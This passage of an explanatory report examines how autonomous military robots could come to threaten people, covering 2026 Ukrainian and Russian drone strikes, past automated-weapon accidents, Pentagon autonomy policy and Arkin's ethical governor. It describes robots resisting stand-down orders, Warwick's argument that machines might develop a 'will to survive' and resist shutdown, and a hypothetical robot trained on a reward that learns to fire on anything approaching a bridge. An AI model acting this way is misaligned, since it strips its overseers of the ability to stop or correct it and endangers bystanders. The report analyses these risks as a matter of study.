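# How Autonomous Military Robots Could Come to Threaten Humans

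## Military robots and what it means for them to threaten humans

Military robots are machines that armed forces use to scout, carry supplies, clear explosives, evacuate the wounded and attack. They fly, drive, sail and travel under water, and people still steer most of them by remote control. Engineers have been automating this work for decades, beginning with navigation, and in a few recent cases software has reportedly also chosen targets. This gives a more practical form to the old fear that groups of armed machines might one day act against people whom nobody with lawful command over them meant to attack. People use the phrase "robots turning on humans" for anything from one mistaken shot to the end of human rule, and the strength of the evidence varies widely across these scenarios.

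### Robots, autonomous weapons and robot reasoning

The basic terms have no universally accepted definitions. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) defined a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. They counted the Predator, a remotely piloted US drone, as a robot because it makes some decisions itself, such as how to navigate, but excluded a remote-controlled toy car because its operator makes all the decisions. This distinction is hard to maintain in a war where a software update can give a remote-controlled cart an autopilot. A more practical definition is that a military robot is any machine, armed or unarmed, that armed forces use and that senses its surroundings and moves or acts on them. This definition includes drones.

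An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human. The US Defense Department's directive uses nearly the same definition, and a UN group of government experts agreed on a similar one in September 2026. France has used a much stricter definition, reserving the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation. The broader definition doesn't require a weapon to be sophisticated, and it arguably covers even a land mine, which kills whoever steps on it without anyone making a decision at that moment.

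Weapons differ widely in their robot reasoning, the process that turns what a robot senses and what people have told it into a choice of action. Some robots follow rules written by programmers, such as firing at any object that approaches a ship above a certain speed. Others use a learned policy, a mapping from observations to actions that software has built from examples or trial and error. A general-purpose AI model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can also direct a robot by turning an order in ordinary language into a series of steps. Engineers can judge a written rule by reading it, but they mostly have to test a learned policy or general-purpose model, and the tests may not resemble the battlefield.

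### Where the human stands

Three phrases describe how much control a person has over an attack. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless someone vetoes the attack. With the human out of the loop, nobody takes part at the moment of attack, although someone launched the weapon and chose roughly where it would go.

Humans were in the loop when robots killed five Russian soldiers north of Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how the soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings. The soldiers were listening for infantry, but remote operators attacked them with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying large-calibre machine guns.

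The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on US warships, usually has a human on the loop. It finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles according to criteria its operators have set, because a missile seconds away leaves no time for a person to approve each shot. A sailor who notices a mistake quickly enough can still stop the gun.

The most detailed public account of an attack with a human out of the loop concerns a Russian strike on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a small winged drone killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times about the wreckage of that drone and others of its type. The drones carried cameras but no antenna for contacting an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. They contained Nvidia minicomputers worth a few hundred dollars each.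 The one in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted and held terrain images for navigation and code for recognising particular kinds of target. The investigators infer that an operator programs a course to a place such as a petrol station, where the software detects an object it was trained to recognise, perhaps a propane tank, and steers the drone into it. This account comes from one side in a war. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, but the article did not show the one that killed the civilians.

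Several incidents are candidates for the first killing by an autonomous weapon. A UN panel reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu 2 drone had hunted down a human target in Libya the year before. Experts cited in Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) believe the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Ukraine may have killed this way earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian drone maker confirmed that in a test two years before, ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), published by the same journal two months later, still treated the deaths as unconfirmed. Ukraine's own rules prohibit leaving the final choice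 of target to a machine. The drones reportedly had a "Terminator mode" that their users could switch on. If so, a commander could change the human's role from one flight to the next.

### What counts as acting against humans

Here, "threatening humans" means that robots act against people whom no lawful commander meant to attack. The killing of the five soldiers at Dobropillya was ordinary war, because they were enemy combatants and the people who killed them meant to. Robots could come to threaten humans in four different ways, which a hypothetical example can distinguish. Suppose an army posts a dozen armed robots at a bridge with orders to stop enemy vehicles.

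In a case of error, the robots have the right goal but fire on a school bus because their software mistakes it for a troop carrier. Automated weapons have already made similar mistakes, as when US Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

A robot pursuing an unintended aim can threaten humans even when it correctly identifies what it sees. Suppose robots guarding a bridge were rewarded in training for each day that no enemy vehicle crossed, and they learned to fire on anything that came near. They would fire on a bus even if they correctly classified it as a bus.

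Robots that obey an illegitimate commander may have no defect. If someone steals the command codes or an officer stages a coup, the robots could carry out an order to fire on a crowd exactly as they would a lawful order.

Robots resist control when they carry on after the army orders them to stand down, or when they act to keep the order from reaching them. A robot that refused an order to shoot prisoners would also be resisting control, but few people would call that a threat. Resistance counts as a threat when it leaves people exposed to harm that the robots' lawful commanders are trying to stop.

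Lin and colleagues had already listed most of these worries, which included serious malfunction, "robots gone wild", hackers who capture robots and turn them on their owners, and robots that refuse a legitimate order. The cases can overlap. A hijacker would probably lock the owners out, for example, so the robot would be under illegitimate command and would also resist its owners. Distinguishing the cases is still useful because they call for different remedies. A better camera might have saved the school bus from an error, but it would not help against a coup.

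The Zaporizhzhia attack fits none of the four cleanly. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news-agency report on the same investigation, adds that the drone crashed into a wall on its way to the petrol station and that its wreckage killed the three civilians. The software may therefore have failed to reach its intended target. But people had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and they are responsible for the deaths much more than the software is. The attack is good evidence that weapons now fly with no human in the loop, but it does little to show that robots depart from what their commanders want.

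The quadcopters near Bakhmut are a more borderline case. If a villager had walked through the area, a drone following instructions to destroy everything would have killed him, and the error would have been as much in the order as in the drone.

### Two measures for judging a route

In this report, a route is a chain of steps that leads from an improvement in robot reasoning to robots acting against people no lawful commander meant to attack. Some routes are terrifying but have very little evidence behind them, while others are well documented but would kill a handful of people, so the report uses two measures to distinguish them.

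The steps by which military robots could come to threaten humans have three levels of evidence. The best-supported steps have been seen in service, such as drones whose machine vision locks onto a target that an operator has already chosen, which Meduza describes as in use at scale in Ukraine. Others have been shown only in tests, such as Ukraine's trials in Russian-annexed Crimea of systems that select targets independently, from which no deaths have been reported. The rest are supported only by argument, such as a robot army that fights off every attempt to switch it off. The Zaporizhzhia drone falls between the first two levels, since Russia flew it in a real attack but was apparently still experimenting. A route with several steps should be considered no more credible than its least-supported step.

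Scale of harm also has three levels. A single incident ends without anyone having to stop it, like the crash that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. A sustained campaign goes on for days or weeks, because the owners cannot stop the robots or because somebody keeps launching them. An example would be hijacked drones striking the same city night after night. In a lasting loss of human control, people cannot recover command even with all the force they have left. The levels reflect how long the harm lasts and whether people can undo it, not how many people die. One incident with a large enough warhead could kill more people than a campaign with small ones.

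### Where the worry came from

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the public to both the word "robot" and the story of a robot uprising. Čapek's robots are artificial workers made in a factory. People arm them to put down human workers, governments then use them as soldiers, and eventually the robots kill nearly everyone. Most retellings leave out that people armed the robots well before the revolt.

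Real machines were far from this. Noone mentions the Schneider Crocodile, a remote-controlled French vehicle of the First World War. In the Second World War, Germany had the Goliath, a small tracked mine, and the Soviet Union had remote-controlled tanks. Human operators controlled all of these machines.

In *March of the Machines* (1997), Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics researcher, argued that a machine takeover was all but inevitable. He reasoned that economic incentives drive automation and that arms races put increasing pressure on militaries to give their robots autonomy. Governments would find this pressure hard to curb. In his view, machines able to modify themselves might then gradually develop a "will to survive", and those that did would be more likely to resist being turned off.

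Reviewers criticized Warwick harshly, with some reason. John Durant objected in the *New Statesman* that Warwick read human motives into machines, as when he suggested that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva pointed out that people facing rebellious machines could send other machines against them. Both objections weaken the claim about a will to survive, but they do little damage to the claim about arms races, which requires only that rival armies each fear being slower, not that machines have motives. Robert Work, the US deputy defense secretary, illustrated this pressure in 2016 when he said that the Pentagon would not delegate lethal authority to a machine but might have to reconsider if authoritarian governments did.

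Lin and colleagues studied the question for a military sponsor. They began with the argument that robots might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do, because robots do not panic, tire or avenge their friends. They asked only that a robot behave better than a human on the battlefield, which they thought a low bar. They were more troubled by how little attention the risks were getting. The Pentagon's plan for unmanned systems from 2007 to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics". The robots of that period were mostly bomb-disposal machines, of which the United States had sent more than 5,000 to Iraq and Afghanistan, and Lin and colleagues thought weaponised autonomous robots might be years away.

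### What is in service in late 2026

Drones now carry out most strikes in the war in Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) takes its figure from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister who was calling for an "Army of Robots" at the time, so the source is an enthusiast. A person still chooses the target in nearly all these attacks, but the last stretch of the flight is now routinely automated. The operator marks a target, machine vision locks onto it, and the drone can finish the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. Drones that fly without any link and pick the final target themselves remain experimental. Meduza dates Russia's tests of them in Zaporizhzhia to May 2026.

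Swarms, in which many robots coordinate with one another instead of each having a person to steer it, are at an earlier stage. Israel used an AI-guided drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, and by 2020 the Pentagon's research agency was working on swarms of 250 armed drones. Groups of drones are often called swarms even when they don't coordinate. The six drones over Zaporizhzhia sent no radio signals, so it is very unlikely that they were coordinating by radio. The simplest explanation is that they flew side by side, each running its own copy of the same program, which means they could still all make the same mistake.

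Ukraine's use of ground robots has changed quickly. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports more than 25,000 supply, evacuation and combat missions in August 2026. In April, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had put the total for the previous three months at 22,000. If the two figures count the same thing, the monthly rate more than tripled. Most of these robots look like flatbed trolleys on tracks, but some now fight. Amir (2026), in *'Not 300 but almost'*, reports that a single remotely operated robot held a position for 45 days. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported in November that Ukraine had sent 28 armed ground robots into an assault without infantry, and that Russian drones beat them.

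These ground robots depend on a satellite link to their operators. Noone credits their move from supply runs to combat largely to Starlink, a satellite internet service that is harder to jam than ordinary radio. Starlink has blocked Russian military use of its terminals since February 2026, and Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to jam it. Full autonomy would remove the need for a link. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that he expects Ukraine to work hard on full autonomy and probably to succeed at scale. For now, even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to cross churned-up mud. The threat of jamming is an example of Warwick's arms-race pressure, because it gives militaries a reason to build independent machines even if nobody wants them for their own sake.

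The United States is reorganising its forces around such weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a timetable that calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and initial operations by 1 October 2027. The command is meant to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in quantity. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has if legislation does not come.

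## Gradual programming and the transfer of decisions to machines

Armies could lose control of their robots without anyone making an obviously reckless decision. Programmers write rules for the situations they foresee, and eventually a robot applies those rules to a situation they did not foresee. Meanwhile, each upgrade gives the robot one more decision that a person used to make, so there may be nobody left who can catch the mistake. There is a long record of real accidents of this kind, although some of the famous ones are poor examples.

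### Rules in situations nobody foresaw

Programmers have to write a weapon's rules in terms of what its sensors can measure. An air-defence crew wants to shoot down missiles, but a radar measures only things like speed, height and direction. A programmer might therefore write a rule that treats anything diving toward the battery above a certain speed as a missile. The rule works well until a friendly jet descends steeply on its way home. The jet meets every condition, so the software labels it a missile, even though nothing has broken and the code does what its author intended.

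Paul Scharre, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls this property brittleness in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He accepts that a machine may outperform a person under normal conditions, much as autopilots have made flying safer. But outside the bounds of its programming, the machine may fail badly because it cannot set its instructions aside and use common sense.

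Programmers cannot write a rule for every situation, because there are too many combinations of conditions. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no conditions matter to robots guarding a bridge, such as whether it is dark, whether the radio link works and whether a civilian car is following a military one. These produce 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing each one in the field for ten minutes would take about twenty years without a break. A simulator that ran a thousand trials a second would finish in under twenty minutes, but it would include only the conditions that engineers had thought of. If a flood closed the main road and sent school buses over the bridge for the first time, engineers could not predict what the robots would do from a million successful trials without that condition.

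*Technology Horizons*, a 2010 study of the US Air Force's scientific aims led by its chief scientist, Werner Dahm, called certifiable trust the greatest technical barrier to gaining the advantages of autonomy. Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario* quotes the study's contrast between "the relative ease with which autonomous systems can be developed" and the burden of verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification suits the job. Daniel Thompson, an adviser at the Air Force's research laboratory, told the magazine that certification becomes much harder as engineers move from autopilots to systems that learn their behaviour. Mathematical proof can establish that code obeys its specification, but not that the specification accounts for every situation the system might face, such as a flood.

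Rare failures are also hard to measure. Testers who want to be 95 per cent confident that a robot misfires less than once per million hours need about three million hours of operation without a misfire. A hundred robots running day and night would take nearly three and a half years to reach that total, and every software update in that time would change the system being tested.

One serious misfire per million hours is a small risk for a single robot, which would misfire about once in 500 years if it ran 2,000 hours a year. But an army with 10,000 such robots would run them for a total of 20 million hours a year and should expect 20 serious misfires. If engineers made the robots ten times safer, the army would still expect two a year, and the chance of at least one in any given year would be about 86 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but large fleets already exist. At their August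 2026 pace of 25,000 missions a month, Ukraine's ground robots would run for 1.2 million hours a year if each mission lasted four hours. Their record under remote control, however, is a poor guide to how often armed, independent machines would misfire.

### What happened in four accidents

Popular accounts often present four accidents as cases of military machines out of control. Official investigations point to quite different causes.

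On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's computer was largely not at fault. The Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. One of them also linked it to a military transponder signal that had probably come from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. The crew broadcast warnings and got no answer, and the captain fired two missiles about seven minutes after the plane took off. The investigation's findings conflict with the familiar account, given in Popular Science, that the ship's automated radar mistook the airliner for a fighter and the crew trusted the computer over conflicting data.

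Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they saw. The accident is therefore weak evidence that the rules were faulty. It is better evidence that human approval does not guarantee safety, because a human in the loop can make the fatal mistake.

The Patriot shootings of 2003 are a much better example of this route. Patriot is a US air-defence system that can identify and engage targets automatically. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight met the programmed criteria. Those criteria were too broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's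 friend-or-foe transponder was probably not working, and the battery lacked its normal communications with other units. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, so they fired. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the jet's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In his later book *Army of None*, Scharre writes that the unit had kept its launchers on standby to avoid another mistake. When a missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired at once without a separate order.

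A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that its operation had been largely automatic and that operators had been taught to trust the software. The task force also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a war zone with some 60 Patriot units, which created millions of opportunities for a misclassification. As in the calculation above, even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen with that many opportunities.

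In October 2007, an automated anti-aircraft cannon seemed to jam during a crowded South African army exercise, then swung around and fired wildly, killing nine soldiers and seriously wounding 14. The accident killed more people than the Patriot shootings, but no software had picked the soldiers as targets. The country's defence force later blamed an undetected mechanical failure. South African newspapers reported that an officer tried to shut the gun down and could not, which illustrates how little a bystander can do once a fast weapon has started firing.

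In August 2010, US Navy operators in Maryland lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unarmed robotic helicopter. Its fail-safe was supposed to return it to its launch point if communications failed, but it instead flew north-north-west toward Washington for about half an hour. Officials alerted the air-defence command and readied F-16 fighters before the operators regained control and brought it home. Nobody was hurt. Popular Science reported that the helicopter came within just miles of the White House. The Navy said that it had entered restricted airspace about 40 miles from the city, and blamed a software problem.

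Popular Science also describes near misses with weapons in Iraq. A C-RAM, an automated gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, targeted a US helicopter as if it were a rocket but did not fire, for reasons that remain unclear. According to another story, SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun, had aimed at friendly forces. The manufacturer confirmed several malfunctions but insisted they had never endangered anyone.

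Of the four well-known accidents, only the Patriot shootings involved both a rule that failed in unforeseen circumstances and people who deferred to it. The shootings are still strong evidence because they happened in war, with a system that the army had tested and used for years.

### How much harm before someone can stop it

The Patriot crews had the authority to hold their fire, but they had little time and little reason to doubt what they saw. Scharre thinks operators keep effective control over an autonomous system only if they can predict how it will behave where they use it and can correct it when it behaves differently. He uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself, which depends on the task, the surroundings and the length of the delay.

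Suppose a robot carries 30 rounds, can attack once every ten seconds, and has a fault that makes it classify farm vehicles as tanks. With a human in the loop, the operator sees a tractor on the screen and refuses the first shot, or at worst notices the wreckage and refuses the second. With a human on the loop who needs a minute to intervene, the robot makes about six wrongful attacks. With the human out of the loop, it can fire all 30 rounds in five minutes. The fault is equally likely in all three cases, but it kills more people as human control weakens, and more still if many robots share it.

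Scharre also draws on the idea of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from studies of nuclear plants and other hazardous technologies. When a system has many interacting parts and little slack between them, small faults can combine in ways nobody anticipated and spread before anyone understands them. Better design, testing and training make such accidents rarer, but Scharre argues that they are inevitable over a long enough period.

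He thinks that commanders may be able to manage the risk of very simple autonomous weapons by using them in limited, controlled settings, such as undersea attacks on military vessels, where no civilians would be present. The risk grows as the weapons become more complex, because operators find it harder to know the limits of the weapons' behaviour. Moving a weapon from the open sea to a city also greatly increases the risk, even if its software stays the same.

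### Handing over one decision at a time

An army can gradually hand targeting decisions to machines without deciding to. A surveillance drone might begin as a flying camera that someone steers by radio, then get an autopilot. Because analysts cannot watch every hour of video, engineers add a sensor that transmits only the few minutes in which something moves. Later they add software that labels what moved, then software that suggests targets, then machine vision that can finish an attack if the radio link drops. Each improvement is sensible and probably saves lives on the operator's side. By the end, however, the person who approves a target is choosing from a list that software compiled from footage that other software selected. That person will not know if the sensor discarded the minutes in which children walked into the building.

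Militaries have strong reasons to keep handing decisions to machines. Jamming is the most urgent reason in Ukraine, while speed matters most in air defence. A soldier can technically override a C-RAM gun, but according to Popular Science may have as little as half a second to decide and act. People need roughly a quarter of a second just to react to a simple signal, which leaves almost no time to work out whether the object on the radar is a mortar shell or a helicopter. In practice, the gun is close to having no human in or on the loop.

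The shortage of operators is less dramatic but affects almost every kind of robot. The Air Force told the writer P. W. Singer that an average of 68 people worked with each Predator drone, most of them analysing its data. People are also the largest cost of maintaining a military, so planners want one person to supervise many machines. At Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, researchers demonstrated a control station from which one person ran four simulated aircraft. They thought one operator could handle a dozen if the aircraft were only watching fixed targets. If a target then got into a truck and drove off, another operator would have to take over that aircraft at once. But saving labour in this way makes supervision worse. Operators in flight tests tended to fixate on one aircraft and neglect the rest, and a NATO study found that performance fell by half when a person went from monitoring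 one drone to monitoring two.

People also become less careful when a system performs well, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. If a system has been right a thousand times, a tired operator has little reason to investigate the next alert, and an officer who overrules the system may have to explain why. Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist, told Popular Science that people often credit machines with powers of discrimination they do not have, frequently because contractors exaggerate, and that the machines then "end up being used in situations where they simply don't belong". Distrusting computers is not a sufficient remedy, because the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to believe theirs.

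David Woods, who studies human-robot coordination at Ohio State University, has proposed a more practical aim, which he calls "the smooth transfer of control". When a decision becomes too complex for a robot, the robot should quickly pass it to a person or another machine that can handle it. But handing a decision to a person requires a working link, someone who is free, and enough time for them to understand the situation. Jamming cuts the link, small crews leave no one free, and fast weapons leave too little time. Armies are therefore least able to take back control under the same conditions that lead them to rely on machines.

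Dahm feared that militaries would let robots take over key functions from people and discover, perhaps ten years later, that the technology was not good enough. He dismissed the idea that machines would seize power.

The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is the clearest recent example of how small the last step in handing decisions to machines can be. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, the main difference between it and drones already in wide use was that software, not an operator, chose the final target. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model that Russia also uses in other versions, and Meduza reports that minicomputers like the one it carried have turned up in other Russian weapons.

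Because these drones had no antenna, their operators also could not call off an attack or see what had gone wrong. Meduza describes large-scale launches at Zaporizhzhia in successive waves. An army that launches such drones learns of a mistake only from other aircraft, spies or the news, so it could repeat the mistake over several waves before anyone corrected the software.

### Rules meant to slow the transfer

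The United States has tried to manage these risks through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, designers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the circumstances. A commander can exercise human judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without anyone controlling the shot. Contrary to many news reports, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

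The directive is stricter about testing. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and it must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get input from an operator. A jammed weapon cannot reach an operator, so its only safe option is to break off, which armies under jamming want to avoid. If machine learning or anything else changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and three must approve it before fielding, although the deputy defense secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

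It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. A Pentagon statement quoted by Breaking Defense after the 2023 revision implied that no programme had yet needed to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough, or officials had granted waivers. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers and changes to the directive, and to report annually on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the revised directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers.

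The directive also does not cover unarmed robots or systems that are not weapons, so the small steps described above, such as using software to filter images or suggest targets, may escape the weapon review even when they shape the attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring the less visible transfers of decisions to machines under review, but it would also make the review much larger.

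American policy is now changing quickly. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June President Donald Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by annual reviews, so that the policy would keep up with AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. Annual reviews could make the rules safer if officials use them to add lessons from accidents, but officials could also use them to approve transferring more decisions to machines each year.

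Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, asked Hegseth what would reduce the risk if a revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). In passages quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause such an incident, hoping that the host country would then restrict US forces.

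Testing in stages is the most practical answer to the verification problem. Engineers begin with simulation, then test the robot on a range with unloaded weapons, and then move to live fire in an empty area. After that they can put the robot into service with a human in the loop and record what it would have done by itself. Comparing those records with the operators' decisions reveals rules that do not fit the real world, without letting the robot act on them. Commanders loosen supervision only after the robot has a good record, and only for places and tasks similar to those where it earned that record. The Air Force laboratory tested automated in-flight refuelling in a similar way, running extensive simulations and then using a crewed Learjet in place of the drone. Bob Smith, one of the laboratory's engineers, said that trust "has to be built up over time".

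Staged testing would very likely have helped in the Tornado case, because a record of friendly jets mislabelled as missiles would have shown that the criteria were too broad. It works less well against enemies, who change their behaviour to exploit whatever the tests missed. At the 1.2 million robot-hours a year in the Ukrainian example, a fleet would also need two and a half years to accumulate the three million clean hours, and armies in Ukraine cannot leave their software unchanged for that long. Staged testing can find common mistakes before they kill anyone, but it cannot certify that the rare ones are gone.

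International rules are even less developed. On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years but left open whether they would be binding. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil and six other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while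 campaigners complained that the mandate had been watered down.

Even a binding treaty might leave much of the problem unsolved. If it banned only weapons with no human involvement, an army could comply by giving one exhausted operator a veto over fifty robots. To slow the gradual transfer of decisions to machines, negotiators would have to specify how much time, information and attention a supervisor needs. These requirements would be harder to define than a ban on weapons with no human involvement, and compliance would be much harder to inspect.

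### Arkin's case for armed robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known argument that armed robots could reduce harm to civilians. He points out that soldiers who are frightened, angry or grieving sometimes kill civilians. When he spoke to Popular Science, the US military had just charged five soldiers with murdering Afghan civilians. He has also cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He argues that a robot feels no fear, anger or grief and doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait to be sure where a soldier would shoot first.

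Arkin's prototype "ethical governor," named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast, is meant to turn this into a working control system. When the rest of the robot's software proposes an attack, the governor checks it against written constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It holds fire by default and allows the attack only if no constraint forbids it and the mission's orders call for it. It then searches the available weapons and aim points for the combination that would do the least harm to civilians and their property, and blocks the attack if that harm would still be too great for the target's military importance.

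Arkin and his colleagues tested the governor in simulations. One was based on a real event in Afghanistan, in which US forces saw Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral but did not attack because their rules protected cemeteries. The simulated drone also held its fire. Arkin limits his claim to certain bounded contexts, and he has supported a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots until they can respect the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. The US government made a related argument in 2018 when, according to the Congressional Research Service, it told other countries that automated identification, tracking and selection of targets could make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

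Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics and a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, has replied that robots cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. The governor applies its constraints to the output of the robot's sensors and software, so if these misidentify a farmer with a shovel as a fighter with a rifle, it can apply every constraint correctly and still approve killing him. A rule that protects cemeteries is relatively easy to program because a map can mark them, but recognising that a wounded man has stopped fighting takes much more judgment. Better perception would weaken Sharkey's objection, and perception has improved a great deal since Arkin built his prototype, but any camera will still have trouble identifying an enemy dressed as a civilian.

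Woods objects more broadly that a simple rules-based approach will never anticipate all the physical and ethical problems of a battlefield. Arkin can answer that a robot needs only to do better than soldiers, who also face situations their training didn't cover. Settling the disagreement would require comparing robots and soldiers in the same difficult conditions, including rare ones, and nobody has that evidence. Comparing averages would not be enough, since robots might commit fewer wrongful killings on ordinary patrols and still cause an occasional disaster that no group of soldiers would have carried out, because some soldiers would have stopped.

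The comparison between robots and soldiers leaves out a third option. Engineers could add a governor to a weapon that a person controls, so that an attack would need the operator's approval and would also have to pass the software's checks. This would stop many crimes of anger while keeping a person who might notice that a supposed fighter is holding a shovel. Scharre prefers this kind of partnership whenever it is possible. It would be slower than a fully autonomous weapon and would still need a communications link, so Arkin's argument is strongest where the delay or the need for a link is unacceptable. Elsewhere, his argument supports adding a software veto much more than it supports removing the human one.

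Good engineering in one country also would not oblige anyone else to copy it. Patrick Lin, who co-wrote the US Navy study of military robots, told Popular Science that it is easy to make "a dumb autonomous robot that kills everything". Nothing reported about the Zaporizhzhia drone suggests that it checked for people near its target. Arkin may well be right about what careful programmers could build, but this danger depends mostly on what armies deploy when they are in a hurry.

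### How plausible the route is

In 2003 a weapon system's programmed rule misclassified a friendly aircraft, people trained to trust the system let it fire, and two men died. Every step leading to a single incident of this kind has therefore already been seen in service. More incidents are very likely as armed fleets grow, even if each robot becomes safer, because opportunities for failure may increase faster than reliability improves. Many will kill a few people, but a misfire at a crowded station or a passenger plane could kill hundreds.

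A sustained campaign of wrongful attacks is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. People would probably keep launching a flawed weapon, either because they could not see what it was hitting or because it was too useful to withdraw. Drones without antennas that fly in waves make this easier to imagine, but no confirmed case exists of a programming error causing wrongful attacks for days. If robots exchange fire with an opposing force, an error could also escalate the fighting beyond what the army that made the error intended.

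Gradually handing decisions to programmed machines is unlikely, on its own, to cause a lasting loss of human control. Robots that follow written rules have no reason to prevent people from switching them off, and they run out of fuel and ammunition unless someone resupplies them. The more realistic danger is that an army comes to depend on its robots. After twenty years of upgrades, it might have too few trained soldiers to fight without them, and its commanders might keep using machines they no longer trusted because stopping would mean defeat. This could happen without the robots resisting anyone, though so far it is only an argument.

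## Robots that learn goals their makers did not intend

Engineers cannot write a rule for every manoeuvre in a dogfight, so they increasingly train robots instead of programming each decision. A trained robot acts on learned habits, which can lead it to pursue a different goal from the one its makers intended. Researchers have produced this failure many times in games and simulations. The best-known story about it describes an experiment that never took place, and no one has confirmed a case in a weapon on a battlefield.

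### How a robot learns from reward

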